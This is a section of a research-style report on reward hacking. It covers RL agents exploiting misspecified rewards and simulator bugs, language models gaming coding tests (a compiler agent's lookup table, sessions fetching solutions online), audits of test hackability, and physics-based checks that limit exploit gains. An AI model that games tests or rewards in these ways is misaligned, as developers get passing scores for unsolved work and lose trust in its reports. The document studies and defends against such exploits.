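The discovery-rate model assumes that a stronger learner finds exploits at a higher rate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this happens. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, a pandemic, blood-sugar monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents of different strength on them. They mostly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, but also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

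Optimizing five of the nine rewards lowered the true reward. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. One traffic reward, for example, used cars' average speed instead of people's travel time. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disturbance. Larger ones stopped the car permanently on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stranded. A developer who had tested only small networks would not have seen this exploit.

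These were faulty rewards in simulators that worked as intended. Pan and colleagues also found one real simulator bug, in Riverraid, where they rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used the bug to hold the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. But in this task, larger networks generally flew better and earned more of the true reward. The study is therefore good evidence that stronger learners exploit flawed rewards more, but it provides hardly any evidence about simulator bugs.

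Later results with language models show that the ability to find exploits is distinct from the tendency to use them. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, where models were only trying to win, a strong model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro used planted bugs far less often than some other models did. When researchers ask models to look for exploits, stronger models do much better, as the coding audits below show. A reinforcement-learning agent in a physics simulator is closer to the second case. It has no tendency to avoid bugs, so whether it exploits one depends on its ability to find it.

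Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated patching directly, though with written regulations instead of physics. A language model proposed strategies for earning points under a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, another model wrote a patch and added it to the rules, and training continued. In five environments, they extended the training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later strategies often kept the old mechanism and adapted to the wording of the patch, as expected from the nearest-unblocked argument when patches target wording. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

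The setup encouraged this result by giving the model a direct incentive to look for new loopholes. Strategies that broke a patch earned nothing, and those that beat the previous best score earned extra. The early peak in the scores is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the exploits left after many patches were worth less.

### Counts from coding environments

Nobody has published figures for physics simulators such as the number of new exploits found per round of patching. The best available figures come from environments where language models learn to program. Exploits there usually depend on flaws in the tests that determine the reward, so the figures illustrate how repeated patching can go but can't be used to predict how many bugs a physics engine contains.

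*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes repeated patching before training. The developers had a "hack agent" look for ways to pass tests without solving the task, starting from tricks they already knew. It found many that they had not seen. They patched these exploits and ran the agent again, and it repeatedly found more. They stopped when it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

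This modest claim was established for one hack agent. The developers did not rely on it for the learner itself, which they expected to find new shortcuts as it improved. They kept auditing during training and gave zero reward to every solution they confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of solutions throughout, but with about 25,000 solutions per training step, even 1 per cent would be 250 hacks a step. The figure also excludes any hacks the auditors missed.

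Audits every one to three days led to 305 fixes in the *Avalon-M1* run. Many of them repaired crashes and wrong grades rather than exploits. The paper doesn't plot discoveries over time, but it does describe what happened after particular patches. After the developers removed later versions of the code from the history of one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit fetched the solution from the internet instead. These sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others.

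In another environment, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine. It built a table of the correct outputs for all the public test programs. The developers had anticipated this and also tested each compiler on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. The agent made its table ignore names and spacing, and it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6 per cent of the programs. According to the paper, a patch should remove the property that makes an exploit possible rather than a symptom of it, and only testing on freshly generated programs would be a complete fix here.

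Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, shows how much the number of exploits found depends on the model searching for them. Rajan asked language models to write wrong solutions that would still pass the tests of 49 programming tasks, and compared each solution with the correct one by running both. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs, with the same tests and instructions. Some of these solutions differed from the correct one only in cases that the task never mentioned. When only cases that the task did mention are counted, the rates were 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

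Repeated runs of the same model also beat more tasks. Each of Sonnet 5.5's three runs beat 28 or 29 tasks, and together they beat 35. Six of those were beaten in only one run, and the Good–Turing estimate is that a fourth run would add about two more. This attacker is therefore finding fewer new tasks with each run, but Sonnet 4's single run had beaten only 11 tasks, and its result gave no sign that the others could be beaten.

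Patching can still achieve a lot against a known attacker. Rajan cites a project in which one model attacked a set of tests and another repaired them, cutting the success rate of Claude Opus 5 from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. The maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. There is no figure for the same attacker on the old version, so the improvement is unknown. Repairs can also be wrong. A language model wrote new tests to block exploits, but 61.9 per cent of them also rejected the correct solution.

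### Physics as an outside standard

Rajan could recognize a wrong program only because each task came with a correct one. The laws of motion give the developer of a physics simulator a better check, because they apply to every policy, including those nobody has seen yet. The contact detector of Zhou and colleagues needs no list of known ejections, and an energy check works however a policy obtained its free energy. Like Ofria's last fix, both methods measure the forbidden quantity directly.

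The laws also make possible patches that weaken many exploits at once, including undiscovered ones. With a 1 ms time step, the weight that swung ten times a second under explicit Euler gained energy about 50-fold in a second. A 0.1 ms step reduces that factor to about 1.5 for every body that vibrates at this frequency, whether or not a policy has learned to exploit it. In the discovery-rate model, this corresponds to removing the reward from a whole group of exploits instead of deleting them one by one, so a stronger learner gains nothing by finding them.

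A learner could respond by vibrating a joint faster. At about 32 swings a second, the energy again grows 50-fold with the shorter step. The developer therefore also needs to limit how fast the motors can shake a joint, as real motors are limited anyway. With this limit and a short enough step, the developer can cap the energy that any policy gains this way. This comes close to achieving the strong claim for integration errors, because no learner can gain much from the errors that remain.

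Other errors have no such ceiling. Newton's laws don't give the friction between a particular rubber foot and a particular floor, so it has to be measured, and measurements have errors. Contact solvers contain shortcuts and numerical constants whose worst effects nobody has worked out. Even with its faulty constant corrected, PhysX could still shoot a cube away because of a real overlap. In a video game, the only standard may be what the designers intended. A known law helps only if someone has turned it into a check. Punch's physicists knew that atoms can't share a point, but their model didn't include that rule.

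Where the checks do apply, they should be judged by how much a policy can still gain, which is also how Dann and colleagues judge a learned simulator. If training discards every rollout that triggers the alarm on the accumulated energy residual, a policy can gain at most the alarm's allowance of 2.5 J per second, plus up to 2 J more. For a robot whose motors deliver 200 J per second, that gain is hardly worth learning, however many exploits could provide it. But 2 J is enough to launch a 10-gram can at 20 metres per second, so small objects need a separate, much lower limit.
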